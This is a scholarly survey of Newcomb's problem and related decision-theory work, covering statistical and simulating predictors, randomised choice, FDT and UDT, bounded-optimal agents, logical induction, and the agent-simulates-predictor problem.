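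### A predictor that uses statistics

Neal tries to show that someone with enough money and few scruples could stage Newcomb's problem today, though some philosophers, including Ahmed, have dismissed it as science fiction. The predictor would sort people into categories by ordinary facts, such as their birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories. An attribute can be useful without influencing the choice; height, for instance, might help just because it is correlated with sex.

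In one of his examples there are two categories:

| | Share of population | Share who take one box | How often the predictor forecasts one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Group B | 20% | 55% | 100% |

If the predictor forecast the more common choice in each group, it would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these figures equal, it instead forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of group A, which brings both to 77%.

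The predictor also has to find out how many people in each group take one box. Asking them would be unreliable, because people often don't choose as they said they would when the money is real. So the predictor deceives a sample of people into thinking they are playing against a predictor of known accuracy, perhaps by bribing others to say that it was right about them. If the sample's choices don't make that accuracy achievable, the predictor tries again with a new sample and a lower figure. Once the claimed accuracy matches what it can achieve, it can run the game honestly, and later participants will have true beliefs about R.

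Neal does not estimate R, but he is confident that it would be substantially above 0.5005, and his worked examples mostly use values from 0.7 to 0.77. He concedes that the search for a matching R might never settle above 0.5, though he thinks this unlikely. The closest thing to evidence comes from a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They had 40 people answer dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas, then told them that a program had used their answers to predict whether they would take one box or two. The program didn't exist. 65% of them took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate how accurate the rule would be for new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 responses.

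Whether the participants then face a Newcomb problem depends on what they know. If a participant knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, she learns nothing about the box from her choice. She should trust the forecast to exactly degree R if the categories depend on something she can't observe, such as a gene variant, or if she knows her category but nothing that distinguishes it from the others.

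Most participants will be somewhere in between. In one example with R at 0.7, a participant has a trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share. She should think the forecast about her is about 56% likely to be right. In a more extreme example, she should think it 77% likely to be right if she takes one box but only 29% likely if she takes both. This violates Neal's condition, but the two figures average 53%, which is still above the threshold, so EDT still recommends one box. EDT and CDT can therefore conflict even when the condition fails.

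### Why take both boxes from this predictor?

The average winnings in the two-group example are:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall because nearly three-quarters of them belong to group B, where the box is always full, compared with about a tenth of two-boxers. But taking one box doesn't move anybody into group B, and within each group two-boxers get $1,000 more.

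Neal reaches the same conclusion through a series of cases. He starts with a version of the smoking lesion in which everybody wants to smoke, and the lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to. The lesion causes no craving for them to notice, so the tickle defence does not apply, but Neal thinks smoking is still the right choice. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because it would have to promote smoking even among people who had never heard of it and so faced no conflict between EDT and CDT. Neal answers that in his version everyone has heard of the lesion.

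Next comes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose a participant knows that either 80% or 20% of adults in Toronto would take one box, and thinks both equally likely. The predictor knows which it is. It fills the opaque box for everyone if one-boxers are the majority and for nobody if they are not. If she considers herself typical and takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is

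(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So EDT recommends one box. Yet if anyone in Toronto gets the million, everyone does, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich only because each treats her own choice as evidence of what the majority does. If the predictor ran the game in many cities, one-boxers would again be richer on average, since a larger share of them would live in cities where the boxes were full.

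The causes that link a person's choice to the forecast are harder to picture in the standard problem. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet, family ties and much else. A participant does not know which differences the predictor uses or how any of them affects people's reasoning. Neal argues that she would take both boxes if she knew all the details, whatever they were, so she should take both without knowing them.

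Pollock's *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) had already argued that neither standard argument is complete, and that considering how the predictor makes its prediction supports a form of CDT. In his main example, as Neal reports it, the predictor relies on a gene with a "one-box" and a "two-box" variant, and an agent could take a test to learn which she has. Pollock thinks everyone would agree that she should then take both boxes, whatever the result. She should therefore take both now, without paying $500 for the test.

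Ahmed rejects this step. Before the test, the agent's choice is a symptom of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so she faces two different problems and may rationally answer them differently. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. Neal suspects that stories about a single gene are too unrealistic to persuade people. He also objects to two of Pollock's further claims. The first is that a rational two-boxer will win $501,000 on average if both variants are equally common. But an agent who believed that would not see taking both boxes as a sign that one was empty, and so would not face a Newcomb problem. The second is that if some property predicts even careful deliberation, the agent's choices are not really voluntary. But then they would be involuntary whether or not a predictor used the property.

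Ahmed's reply still has force against Neal, who also reasons from what the agent would do if she knew more. But the evidential theorist now has to defend one-boxing in a case where we know how the predictor works, and where learning one's group would remove the reason to one-box. Most people find the same reasoning unconvincing in the smoking lesion. Neal suggests that one-boxing persists because people reason differently when they are uncertain. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, although they would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. This may explain why people take one box, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

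### A predictor that simulates the agent

Neal doubts that statistics could produce an accuracy like 0.9999. Some people's choices will depend on whether a certain memory surfaces, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail, along with the room they are in.

If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, as functionalists believe, then the simulation is conscious too. An agent who knows that the predictor works this way can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. Suppose she thinks both equally likely and cares how much the real participant gets. By CDT's own calculation, the advantage of taking one box is

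0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box, as EDT does. Neal gave a shorter version of this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The argument matters because people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect. If only a simulation could be that accurate, this intuition does not support EDT over CDT.

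The agent need not think the two possibilities equally likely. If s is her probability of being the simulation, CDT favours one box when s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000, that is, when s is above 1/1001, or about a tenth of one percent. Even someone fairly sceptical about conscious simulations should take one box if her s is above that threshold. Neal does not discuss agents who merely suspect that the predictor uses simulation, but on these figures a slight suspicion could reverse CDT's advice.

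The argument depends more on what the simulation wants. If it doesn't care about the real participant, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. The agent should then decide as if she were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's and it can never be sure it isn't her. But he also stipulates that participants in a Newcomb problem do not care what other participants receive. So for the argument to work, the simulation must regard the real participant as itself, which a selfish agent might not do.

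It is also unclear whether anyone could build such a predictor. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state. Neal guesses that a close, conscious copy is possible in principle, but that some people's copies would often choose differently from them. If a simulation could work without being conscious, he would treat it like a statistical predictor and take both boxes. A program on an ordinary computer would be far easier to copy, but he regards that as a separate problem and is not sure that a program and a person should answer it the same way.

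### Agents that toss coins

Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal finds this rule arbitrary and compares it to punishing participants who use logarithms. But without the rule, a predictor with accuracy R across the population may not be that accurate for an agent who knows how she will randomise.

Suppose that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two halves apart, but can't foresee how any random choice will turn out, forecasts one box for the first half and two for the second. It is right 80% of the time about each act:

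P(forecast one box | takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Suppose a participant has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 and knows that the predictor forecast one box. The forecast is certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both. Before she randomises, her probability that it will be right is therefore 0.8, the same as R. But her act no longer gives her any evidence about the opaque box, which is full either way, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. If she would do this whatever the random device said, she never belonged to the first half.

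A predictor that responds only to the more likely choice is also easy to exploit. An agent who could commit to taking one box with a probability just above 1/2 would always find the opaque box full and would collect the extra $1,000 nearly half the time, for an average of almost $1,000,500. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that the predictor instead fill the box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. This restores the original conflict, since EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, but the predictor's accuracy can then fall to 1/2.

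Randomising can also help against a predictor that runs several imperfect simulations. Neal works through a case with three simulations, in which the predictor fills the box if at least two of them take one box. He assumes that the real participant and all three simulations take one box with the same probability p. The chance that the box is full is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983. A single simulation that takes both boxes does no harm, because the other two outvote it. So a very small chance of two-boxing sometimes wins the real participant an extra $1,000 and hardly ever empties the box. Always taking one box pays exactly $1,000,000, and the best random strategy pays eight cents more.

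The participant would choose the same p from the inside. She has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, in which case her choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The two considerations balance when

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000

which gives the same 0.99983. If she leaned towards a higher p, taking both boxes would look better, and if she leaned towards a lower one, taking one box would, so the strategy is stable. EDT and CDT agree about this, provided that the choice of p, and not the way the random choice turns out, is her evidence about the other copies.

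Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated participants as one person who must always make the same choice. Neal is right that their acts can differ, but this is less of a problem for FDT, since four copies can run the same procedure, settle on the same p and still get different results from their random devices.

### Two predictors with the same accuracy

Two predictors can each correctly predict 75% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers by different methods. The first tosses a coin. On heads it runs the agent's decision procedure and forecasts its output, and on tails it guesses at random, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The second uses only demographic data. The population consists of two equally large groups, one in which 75% of people take one box and one in which 25% do, and the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each person's group.

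For an agent who follows EDT and doesn't know which group she is in, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000 with either predictor, so she takes one box. If she learns her group and how people in it usually choose, she knows what the demographic predictor has forecast. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she takes both. The same information doesn't change her choice when the predictor runs her decision procedure, because she can't know what the procedure returns until she has finished deliberating.

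FDT distinguishes the two predictors from the start. The procedure-running predictor would fill the box with probability 0.75 if her procedure returned "one box" and with probability 0.25 if it returned "both", so FDT recommends taking one box. The other predictor relies on demographic data, which her procedure's output would not change, so against it FDT recommends taking both. Soares and Fallenstein emphasise that the predictor's knowledge of the procedure may be partial. An artificial agent would already face a Newcomb-like problem if its programmers could predict with 90% accuracy whether it would cooperate with them.

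| | Runs the procedure half the time | Uses demographic data |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, agent doesn't know her group | One box | One box |
| EDT, agent knows her group's habits | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | Both boxes, unless the agent might be the simulation | Both boxes |
| FDT | One box | Both boxes |

A predictor that runs the agent's own decision procedure is an idealisation. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a forum post about FDT and its relatives, argues that it is usually implausible to treat an imperfect predictor as one that is perfect some of the time and guesses at random the rest, since real predictors will foresee some decision procedures better than others. A predictor that is right about 75% of people might be right about nearly everyone who follows CDT and do no better than chance with everyone else. An agent would then need to know how accurate the predictor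 is for procedures like hers.

FDT's answer to the demographic predictor also depends on how many people in the predictor's data share the agent's decision procedure. Suppose 30% of the agent's group follow the same procedure as she does, 45% take both boxes for other reasons, and 25% take one. If the shared procedure returned "both", 75% of the group would take both boxes, and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty for everyone in the group. If it returned "one box", 55% would take one box, and everyone in the group would find the million. FDT would then recommend one box even against a predictor that uses only statistics. If only 10% of the group shared the procedure, they could not change the majority, and FDT would recommend both.

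Neal considers this way of applying FDT rather extravagant, but it follows naturally from the idea that an agent chooses for every instance of her procedure. He also points out that if FDT instead recommends taking both boxes from a statistical predictor, its followers can expect to end up poorer than one-boxers, and its defenders can no longer criticize CDT for the same kind of result.

He also argues that FDT adds little when the predictor is a conscious simulation, since CDT already recommends taking one box there. FDT could still matter for predictors that model the agent's reasoning too crudely to create another conscious being but closely enough that the forecast depends on what the reasoning concludes, though Neal is unsure whether any exist. A friend who knows which arguments the agent finds convincing, and works through them to predict her choice, seems a plausible example. If this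 friend had filled the boxes, FDT would recommend taking one and CDT would recommend taking both.

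## What is rational for an agent that cannot compute everything?

The theories compared so far disagree about how an agent should evaluate its options, but in their standard forms they all assume that it can finish the evaluation. An agent is *logically omniscient* if it knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella trace logical omniscience to the standard model of knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever holds in every world it considers possible. Logical truths hold in every such world, so the agent knows all logical truths.

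Probability theory has a similar consequence. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the true claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Since a mathematical truth follows from anything, B follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent with coherent probabilities must be as sure of B as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace this complaint back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They distinguish two ways of not knowing what a computer will output. Someone may not know the input, which no amount of thought will reveal, or she may know both the input and the program but not have worked out the result. The second is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for it.

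Real agents are far from omniscient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's point that nobody could check even 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (A truth table for 140 propositions has about 1.4 × 10⁴² rows. The article refers to pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) A common reply is that theories of rationality describe ideal agents, much as introductory physics leaves out friction, and that real agents should imitate these ideal ones as well as they can. But physicists later add friction back in, while many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final.

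### A bet on a digit of pi

Some ideals also cannot be approached gradually. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi (0 or 1). Under the standard theory, an agent should work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1. No real agent is likely to manage that, and calculating the first trillion digits would bring it no closer to knowing this one. An agent that can't predict remote digits better than chance should apparently value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6, but a theory that assumes omniscience cannot explain why.

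It is hard to define a good answer to a single question of this kind. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that the best answer is the truth, so if the digit is 1, a program that prints "1" without calculating anything gives the best answer. MacFie concludes that we can only evaluate a method over a range of questions.

Omniscience also causes trouble when the agent's environment contains a description of the agent. In a simplified version of the seller's offer, one option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 when run on this same problem, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what its program will do. If it will take the 0.5, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that. If it will take the other option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5. Therefore no deterministic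 agent can both know the values of its options and always choose the better one.

### Deciding how long to think

An obvious remedy is Good's 1971 proposal that a rational agent maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by deliberating. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) explains why this is difficult to apply to one decision at a time. A chess program with a time limit should examine whichever lines of play lead it to the best move before time runs out. Finding those lines is another calculation, often harder than the original one, and it uses up the same limited time. The program would then have to decide how long to spend deciding what to examine, and so on without end.

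Stopping at a fixed point, such as a set number of moves ahead, often works well in practice. But the agent can't show that this is the right place to stop without doing the calculation it was trying to avoid. MacFie faces the same regress, because the theorist who compares methods of reasoning also has limited time. He simply assumes that the theorist can do whatever analysis is needed.

### The best program for the machine

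Russell and Subramanian end the regress by evaluating programs instead of acts or deliberations. Let M be a machine, E the set of environments it may face, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of running program l on that machine in those environments. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs

l\* = the program l, among those that M can run, that maximises V(l, M, E)

A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold a very large but finite number of different chess programs. At least one of them has the best expected score under tournament conditions, including time limits. Nobody knows which one, but the computer can run it, so the standard doesn't require anything impossible.

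For simpler machines, Russell and Subramanian can find the best program. They consider a mail sorter that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable moment. In a small example, the machine has three procedures, worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, and the machine uses the best answer it has by then. The most accurate procedure finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the machine runs all three from quickest to slowest, it has only the first answer 50% of the time and the second answer 30% of the time, which is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The designer does this calculation in advance, so the machine does not have to.

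Oesterheld and colleagues object that this merely moves the decision from the agent to the designer. Finding the best program is usually very hard, and a designer whose own environment contains predictors may face the same paradoxes.

As it stands, Russell and Subramanian's definition does not cover Newcomb's problem. In their model, what happens next depends only on the current state of the environment and the agent's act, so nothing in the environment can read the program. If we add a predictor that reads the program and has an accuracy of 0.9, each program is worth what EDT assigns to the corresponding act, so the best program takes one box. If the predictor instead relies on something the choice of program doesn't affect, such as where the machine was built, the opaque box has the same contents for every program, so the best program takes both boxes.

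This brings back the dispute over whether the best design determines the best act. A causal theorist can agree that the designer should install the one-boxing program and still say that its act forgoes $1,000. Russell and Subramanian rank programs because computation takes time, and a standard for acts alone may require a move that no program could find before the deadline. But any machine can easily do the calculation that favours taking both boxes, and then take them, so the agent's limits give no reason in this problem to evaluate the program instead of the act. Using bounded optimality to defend one-boxing therefore requires a separate argument, such as the ones for policy selection.

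### Paying for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) stays closer to ordinary expected utility. The agent chooses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that runs one particular algorithm. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, the information the agent receives, the machine's output and the machine's *complexity*. Complexity can mean running time, memory use or even how hard the algorithm is to think of.

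Suppose someone wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. If her confidence in her answer is p, the expected value of answering is 2,000p − 1,000 dollars. A test that would raise her confidence from 90% to 99% adds $180 to that value, so she should run it only if avoiding the effort is worth less than $180 to her.

The number is either prime or not, so a logically omniscient agent would set p to 0 or 1. Halpern and colleagues allow values in between by including impossible states, in which a composite number counts as prime or a machine halts sooner than it really does, and the agent spreads its probability over these as well. But their model takes the probabilities as given. Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which applies the same approach to games, acknowledges that working out such probabilities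 may itself take a lot of computation. So the regress returns for an agent that has to find them.

The approach does account for behaviour that otherwise looks irrational. Absorbing evidence takes effort, so an agent should stop when the next piece would take more effort than it is likely to be worth. Two people who start with slightly different opinions may be offered the same evidence and end up on opposite sides, because one stopped listening before the evidence began to favour the other side. The approach also assigns a value to help with a calculation. Learning half the digits of a safe's combination gives an agent no information about the secret inside, so it has no value by the usual measure, but it greatly shortens the search for the combination.

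Halpern and colleagues also review a second approach, which limits the agent's computing resources instead of deducting their use from its payoff. The agent is a finite automaton, a device with N internal states and no other memory. At each step it can play safe and gain nothing, or take a risk that makes money in good times and loses money in bad times. It gets informative signals only when it takes the risk. Good and bad times alternate at random. They prove that, as N grows and changes become rarer, some very simple automata come as close as one likes to the average payoff of an agent that is always told which times it is in. With a gain or loss of 1 and a 0.1% chance of change at each step, the fully informed agent averages 0.5. In their experiments, an automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15.

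Neither model includes a predictor. In the automaton model, changes between good and bad times don't depend on which automaton the agent uses. In the Turing-machine model, the probabilities of the states are fixed before the agent chooses a machine, so the answer to Newcomb's problem depends, as with Nozick's two payoff tables, on whether the states describe the contents of the box or the accuracy of the forecast. Including computation in the agent's utility does not remove this dependence, so someone has to choose between the causal and evidential descriptions before using the model to get an answer.

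### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues ask what an agent should learn over a long series of decisions, rather than what it should do in any single one. At each step t, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no rewards to the options the agent turned down.

The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, for instance all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. At each step, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

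1. **It does not overestimate.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T steps must have no positive limit: for any margin above zero, it eventually stays below that margin.
2. **It covers every hypothesis.** A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent when hₜ is greater than eₜ. If this keeps happening for ever, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations at some set of steps, and the hypothesis must have failed. Its record, the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the tests, must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

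When a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to earn, the agent may ignore that promise only if it keeps trying the advice and keeps earning less than promised. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain payment, which varies, and a bet on a new, more remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises exactly that amount. Following this advice always earns what was promised, so the agent must eventually estimate its reward to be at least that much. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this advice will on average earn more than promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. Its estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 or the certain payment, whichever is higher, and since it may not overestimate, it must actually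 earn that much. It can do so only by taking the bet when the certain payment is below 0.5 and refusing it when the payment is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction at each step. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again. The auction needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses do, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

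Their main guarantee is that if the agent can efficiently identify, at every step t, an option that will yield a reward of at least Lₜ if taken, then its average reward will in the limit be at least the average of Lₜ. The same holds for options whose rewards are unpredictable to an agent with its computing power, with the mean reward in place of Lₜ. In the simplified seller's offer, the agent learns to take the certain reward of 0.5.

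When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, each gets in the limit at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it could guarantee itself by a single fixed act whatever the other did. For any pattern of joint play that gives both more than this, there are two such agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, so two agents can settle on cooperation even though each cares only about the current round. This can happen if, whenever one of them tests the hypothesis that defecting yields 3, the other happens to defect too. The test then yields only 1, which counts against the hypothesis. But other pairs of agents that satisfy the same definition settle arbitrarily close to mutual defection, and the criterion favours neither outcome.

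In a repeated Newcomb's problem where the predictor foresees every choice, including the agent's tests, one-boxing always pays $1,000,000. The guarantee then implies that the agent learns to take one box almost every time. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in Newcomb-like problems, and that, as far as they know, nobody has given a formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs there. Their agents do without such an account because they learn from what they earned when they made each choice. What they learn to choose therefore also depends on how the predictor works. If it bases its forecast on the agent's birthplace, the forecast is the same every time, and the agent's tests will show that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

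A causal theorist objects that a one-boxer would have earned $1,000 more by taking both boxes. She can't state this objection within the theory, which doesn't include rewards from options the agent turned down. Oesterheld and colleagues leave out such rewards on purpose, partly because of paradoxes like the seller's offer. That is a good reason for a theory of learning to omit them, but it doesn't show that her comparison is mistaken. The theory also can't be used to advise someone who meets the predictor only once, because any single choice is compatible with it.

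### A market in mathematical sentences

These agents learn how much reward their choices bring, but they need not have consistent beliefs about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction* to produce such beliefs. They treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, the reasoner announces new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently (in polynomial time) exploits the market.

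Logical induction weakens the traditional demand that a rational agent never be vulnerable to a Dutch book. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't could make a sure profit from the agent, so only a logically omniscient agent would meet that demand. A logical inductor may lose such a bet, but it won't keep losing indefinitely to the same efficient strategy.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction values shares in every assignment of truth values that is consistent with what the prover has established so far. In each of these assignments, one share in a sentence and one in its negation are together worth $1, even if neither will ever be proved. Prices in this market therefore don't measure only how likely a sentence is to be proved.

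Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. On each day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders, limiting how much each can lose and giving less weight to those further down. It then searches for prices at which the combination can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true, so the combination's total gains never reach $1. If any one of the traders could exploit the market, the combination would too, so none of them can.

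In the long run this gives the reasoner many of the virtues of an omniscient one. Its prices converge to limits that obey the laws of probability, and it never becomes certain of a sentence that its axioms leave undecided. It can also recognise patterns long before it can prove them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. If an efficient program produces one theorem a day, the price of each new theorem on the day it appears gets closer to $1 as the days go on, even if the proofs arrive much later. And if remote decimal digits of pi are unpredictable, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches ten cents.

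The market can price sentences about its own prices without contradiction. For each day, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. A high price would make the sentence false, and a low price would make it true. These daily prices approach 50 cents and stay so close to it that no efficient method can predict which side they will fall on.

None of this constrains the reasoner's beliefs much after a limited amount of computation. Exploitation requires unlimited gains, so the definition allows any prices for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how fast their algorithm improves, and they call it "ultimately impractical". Demski and Garrabrant note that any computable set of beliefs about logic must leave something out, because there are more consequences to consider than it can hold.

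Logical induction also isn't a method for choosing what to do, or even what to think about next. An agent could use the prices as probabilities and maximise expected utility, but according to Oesterheld and colleagues this fails because it is hard to say what would follow from acts the agent doesn't take. Suppose traders bet on how much one-boxing would pay, and the bet is called off if the agent takes both boxes. If the agent always takes both, no trader can profit by correcting the bet's price, so the agent may never learn that one-boxing would make it rich. It could find out by occasionally choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require that. Their own agents try one-boxing because a hypothesis that recommends it predicts a higher reward than they expect to earn.

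## What if the agent can work out its predictor's answer?

In April 2010 Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power costs a bounded agent almost a million dollars, although one would expect it to help or at worst to go unused. He called the problem "agent simulates predictor". In the discussion of Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011), he credits Wei Dai and others with earlier prisoner's dilemmas that raise a similar difficulty.

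In this case, the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. After the simulation, it knows the forecast with probability 1, whichever act it conditions on, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows the empty box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't calculate the forecast would take one box, and if the predictor foresaw that, the agent would get $1,000,000.

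UDT seemed to have solved this kind of problem. When both boxes are transparent and full, a UDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind because it evaluates policies as if it had not yet looked. Simulating the predictor reveals the same fact as looking into a transparent box. If we treat the calculated forecast as an observation, the agent has four policies:

| Policy | Correct forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
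| Always take one box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Act as forecast | Either would be correct | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither would be correct | $1,001,000 or nothing |

Always taking one box is the best of these policies, unless the predictor has more than a 1000/1001 chance of forecasting one-boxing for a contrary agent. But UDT counts only memories and sensory data as observations. It treats a forecast that the agent has calculated as mathematical knowledge, which the agent takes for granted when comparing policies.

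### Stronger axioms against longer proofs

Slepnev restated the problem in terms of proofs. His agent examines every proof up to some length M and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. The predictor examines only much shorter proofs, but it has an extra axiom, that the agent's proof system is consistent. With that axiom it can reason as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box holds some sum X.
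2. It will therefore also prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
3. If it takes one box anyway, it must have found another proof, that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000.
4. But if it really takes one box, it gets a single definite sum, so these two proofs about one-boxing contradict each other.
5. The agent's proof system is consistent, so this cannot happen. The agent will take both boxes.

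The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The agent can't take the last step itself, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Patrick LaVictoire compared two cases to show how much the outcome depends on which party has which advantage. One party reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first act for which it finds a proof. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box.

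In the first case, the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length, and the predictor uses PA with no limit. The agent can quickly prove that the predictor will be right about it, and therefore that the opaque box is full if and only if it takes one box. This rules out a payoff of $1,001,000. The agent next proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor can prove this in PA by tracing the agent's finite search, so it fills the box.

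In the second case, the agent and the predictor swap proof systems and limits. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by tracing the predictor's search, and so prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000 for two-boxing. The agent therefore takes both boxes either way. This has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

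One could argue that the agent in the second case should take both boxes, because PA cannot prove that ZFC's theorems are true and so gives the agent no grounds for trusting the predictor. But the agent in the first case also lacks the time to simulate the predictor, so the two cases differ in more than trust. Demski notes that the strength of the axioms is not a separate issue for logical inductors, since an inductor with enough computing time comes to trust the results of stronger systems. Even an agent that trusts its predictor completely is tempted to take both boxes, because once it has calculated that the box is full, doing so still looks $1,000 better.

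### Does the problem punish the agent for how it thinks?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to compare decision theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it reaches its decision. One of Slepnev's readers argues that Drescher's problem is ill-posed for a similar reason. On this reader's account, a decision theory takes a description of the world and a set of preferences, and returns a strategy that assigns a decision to each observation. What happens in the world can depend on the strategy but not on the theory that produced it. Drescher's predictor reasons directly about the agent's theory and computing power, which this account rules out.

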